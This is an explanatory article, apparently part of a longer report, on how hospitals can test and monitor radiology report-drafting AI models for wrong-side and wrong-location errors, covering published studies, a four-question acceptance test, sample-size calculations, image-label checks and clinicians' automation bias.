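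Silent running needs some adapting for a model that answers questions, because no one submits questions during a silent run. Software could generate them from finished reports. If a report describes consolidation in the left lower lobe and a clear right lung, the software would generate a question about each lower lobe and compare the model's answers with the report.

A reader study then tests clinicians and software together. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used the two-session design described earlier, on a scale that one hospital could copy. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 brain scans with and without AI software. The software made at least one false mark on half of the scans, so the design also tests whether readers accept false marks.

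### Few studies count wrong locations

Neither of the two prospective studies of report drafting described here lists wrong sides or regions among its main results. At Northwestern, radiologists used the model's drafts for 11,980 live readings and averaged 160 seconds per report, down from 189. Reviewers then rated 800 reports, half of them written with the model, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Huang and colleagues sorted the errors into context, extraneous content and omission, but a nodule placed in the wrong lung could fit any of these categories.

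They also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to finished reports. There were 16 in 11,980 reports before the model was introduced and 17 in 11,980 with it, or about 0.14%. But addenda record only errors that somebody noticed. Weng and colleagues found clear side errors alone in 1.2% of the Taiwanese reports described earlier, about nine times that rate. The hospitals differ, so the comparison is rough, but a steady number of addenda is weak evidence that side errors are rare.

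*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Junior radiologists who started from the model's draft wrote their reports 18.3% faster than those who worked alone, and their reports scored 4.36 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.12. Experts rated overall quality and agreement, so naming the wrong side of the chest would lower a report's score, but the score would not identify the error.

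The largest expert review of drafts among these studies was retrospective. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists checked reports from 600 Mayo Clinic examinations, with three radiologists per examination. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI's reports and 3.0% of the originals. "Sentence errors", a category that combines location mistakes with others such as invented findings and wrong severity, affected 12.3% of the AI's reports and 11.0% of the originals.

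Smaller evaluations identify the problem, but most don't report how often it occurs. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) lists findings on the wrong side or in the wrong region as a type of error in generated chest reports. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a radiologist who audited 100 reports from RadVLM noticed findings on the wrong side and asked for "stricter side-checking". RadVLM had done well at drawing boxes around named anatomy, so a model can evidently draw accurate boxes and still write the wrong side in a report.

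In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged 1,582 errors in a set of chest and abdominal reports, and 2% to 6% of them, or roughly 30 to 95, were wrong locations. The researchers had planted most of the errors themselves, so the share is weak evidence of how often models make this mistake. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* cites a study of mammography detectors, which are not VLMs, with 18 location errors. Eight of the marked spots were benign lesions.

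The gap is part of a broader weakness in the evidence. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies. Five were prospective, and none had a low risk of bias. The review measured safety by significant errors, omissions and unsupported findings. A nodule reported in the wrong lung is an omission on one side and an unsupported finding on the other, so two studies could count the same mistake differently.

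### Four requests for each study

A hospital that wants to know how a model handles regions therefore has to test it. The example test below is based on published methods, mainly the changed-region questions and the absent-anatomy tests, but nobody has validated it as a whole.

Take a chest film with consolidation only in the left lower lobe. The tester puts four questions to the model, each in a new session so that earlier answers can't influence later ones:

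1. Is there consolidation in the left lower lobe?
2. Is there consolidation in the right lower lobe?
3. Is there a fracture in the left hip?
4. Is there consolidation anywhere on this film?

The first instruction names the region with the finding, and the second names the matching region on the opposite side. The third names a region that the film doesn't show, and the fourth covers the whole image. The pattern of the model's answers helps to identify the fault.

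| Model's behavior | Left lower lobe | Right lower lobe | Left hip | Whole film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the request | Yes | No | Not shown | Yes |
| Ignores the region | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confuses left and right | No | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| Always says yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always says no | No | No | No | No |

The set also needs films without consolidation, because otherwise the correct answer to the fourth question would always be yes. Findings should be equally common on both sides, so that a model can't score well by favoring one.

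To test scope, the tester can add "Answer only this question" to the prompt and mark each sentence of the reply as inside or outside the request. Like the earlier rib-fracture test, this works only on films where the model mentions something outside the question when asked for a full description.

The answer key needs as much care as the questions. In the Mayo Clinic review, only one of the three radiologists flagged more than 80% of the errors, and about 15% of the original reports contained at least one error. When Sharma and colleagues had their three most senior radiologists recheck the errors first rated critical, the share of AI reports with such an error fell from 4.6% to 3.1%. A key copied from old reports would include their side errors, so two radiologists should answer the acceptance test's four questions from the images, with a third to settle disagreements.

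### How many cases are enough

Suppose the model answers each of the four questions correctly in 90% of studies. If its errors are independent, the chance that all four answers are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656,

or about 66%. In 300 studies, roughly 197 would have four correct answers and 103 would have at least one wrong one. To get all four right in 90% of studies, the model would need about 97.4% on each question.

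Real errors are unlikely to be independent. All four answers could be right in as many as 90% of studies if the model's errors fall on the same difficult films, but in only 60% if no two errors fall on the same film. A hospital should count the studies with four correct answers instead of multiplying average accuracies.

A model that makes no errors in testing may still make them in use. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that is wrong in 1% of cases therefore has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of making no errors in 300 cases. The rule of three gives the highest error rate compatible with an error-free test, at 95% confidence, as about 3/n. This limit is 1% after 300 cases without an error and about 10% after 30. If the model makes three errors in 300 cases, the upper limit is about 2.6%.

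The four questions about one film count as one case here, because a film that causes one wrong answer may cause others. Three hundred films with four questions each are 300 cases, provided each film comes from a different patient.

An overall figure can also hide a group in which the model fails, so some groups need their own counts:

- **Small lesions.** Models had the most trouble locating these, and a few large, obvious findings can raise the average.
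- **Unusual anatomy.** This includes mirrored organs, a missing lobe or kidney, and structures displaced by a tumor or surgery.
- **Left and right.** Separate counts expose a model that favors one side.
- **Each type of image and view.** A result on standing chest films doesn't cover CT, or even portable films taken at the bedside.

One film can count toward several groups. For example, a portable film showing a small nodule in the left lung counts toward three. Even so, a set of 300 films might contain only 30 small lesions, and if the model made no errors on those, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The hospital may never have enough cases of rare anatomy. About one person in 10,000 has mirrored organs, so finding 30 such people would take scans from about 300,000 patients. Mirrored copies of ordinary scans can replace some of the missing cases, but the hospital should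 report results on these copies separately.

### Comparing the request with the image

Software can stop some requests that don't match the image before they reach the model. Medical images usually come in DICOM format, with a header that stores details such as the body part and, often, the side. A simple check compares the header with the organ and side named in the question. If a clinician asks about the left hip and the header lists "chest", the software returns the request. ACR asks practices to document their rules for which images go to which model, and this check could be one of them.

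The header can't show whether the film includes the whole chest, because a film that stops above the base of the lungs is still labeled "chest". A second check therefore runs a detector or segmentation tool on the image to list the structures in view, and blocks the question if the lower lobe isn't among them.

A wrong label can defeat one or both of these checks. If a knee film is labeled "chest", the header check allows a question about the lungs, but the detector finds no lungs and blocks it. If a film of the left knee is labeled "right", both checks can fail. The label matches a question about the right knee, the detector confirms that the image shows a knee, and without a visible side marker the image may not show which knee it is. The detector can also be wrong, as the segmentation tools were when they swapped the liver and spleen on mirrored scans.

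False alarms limit how strict the checks can be. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images have a wrong body-part label and the detector catches 180 of them. If it also flags 3% of the 9,800 correct labels, it raises 294 false alarms, and only 38% of its alarms are real. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alarms without checking them.

Existing checks on finished reports have the same difficulty. Weng and colleagues describe earlier systems that compare the side in a report with the order data, or the side in an order with the patient's written history. These systems catch contradictions, but they can't flag an error if the order, the label and the report all name the wrong side. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a comparison on 898 reports flagged for possible side errors. A commercial text tool was right in 36% of cases. ATARI, a generative AI prototype,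 was right in 97.4% with questions about the text and 98.3% when it also used the image. Because the test used only flagged reports, it doesn't show how many side errors were never flagged.

General language models are a less certain safeguard. In another experiment cited there, GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors planted in 200 reports, including left-right mix-ups, while senior radiologists found 89.3%. Newer models haven't always done well at this task, according to the title of *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*.

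### Whether clinicians notice a wrong location

Experiments with wrong advice suggest that it is risky to rely on a clinician to catch what the checks miss, as most plans for using these models do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

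A box around the finding may not help physicians catch wrong AI advice, even though they can check what is inside it. In 2022, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box on the X-ray, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians with the box were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also accepted advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether or not it was correct.

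Neither experiment tested location errors separately. The mammography suggestions were ratings of suspicion, and every wrong suggestion about a chest X-ray named the wrong diagnosis rather than placing the right diagnosis in the wrong lung. A wrong location might be easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis, because a reader who looks at the box will see clear lung inside it. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, radiologists could detect local errors when the explanation let them check the lesion itself. Radiologists have less to check in a written draft, and one who has already seen the pneumonia can easily miss an incorrect "left" in an otherwise accurate sentence.

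The Chinese trial suggests that a draft can strongly influence its reader. Radiologists who had the model's draft diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, while those without it diagnosed pneumonia in 36.1% of the same patients. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to greater confidence. It could also mean that some radiologists accepted false findings, and the two rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

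A hospital could measure the risk directly by adapting the design of Kim and colleagues. Away from patient care, five radiologists would each edit 40 drafts, ten of which name the wrong side. If they missed 15 of the 50 wrong sides, 30% of these errors would remain after review. If a model named the wrong side in 2% of its drafts, about six in every 1,000 reviewed reports would still name the wrong side. Radiologists might miss more in live work, where errors are rarer and they are busier.

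### Monitoring after launch

ACR advises hospitals to watch for changes in a model's performance and to decide in advance when they would stop using it. ACR's registry, Assess-AI, compares a model's output with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. The registry covers findings such as pneumothorax, pleural effusion and misplaced tubes, and lets hospitals compare their results with national figures. If a label records only that a pneumothorax is present, a model that puts it in the wrong lung will still match the label.

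Comparing the model's output with the signed report can also miss errors when the model drafts the report. If the draft names the wrong side of the body and the radiologist signs it without noticing, the comparison counts the error as agreement. The hospital needs a sample of cases in which a radiologist reads the image without having seen the draft.

A small sample can catch a big change in the error rate. Suppose a hospital checks 50 answers a month and investigates if two or more name the wrong side. If the true error rate were 1%, the hospital would investigate needlessly in about 9% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, it would have about a 72% chance of detecting the change in any given month.

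Records of radiologists' edits can also help if the hospital checks which words they changed. ACR suggests tracking how often users override or modify a model's results. At Northwestern, radiologists made 31 changes for every 100 words the model had written in a typical chest draft. Replacing "left" with "right" counts as only one change, so it is hard to notice in such a total. Software can log every edit to a side, lobe or organ separately and send those cases for review.

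A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so the hospital should repeat the four-request test before switching. ACR asks manufacturers to notify customers before deploying a new version. A hospital that uses a model through an online service should check that its contract requires this notice, because otherwise the model could change without the hospital knowing.
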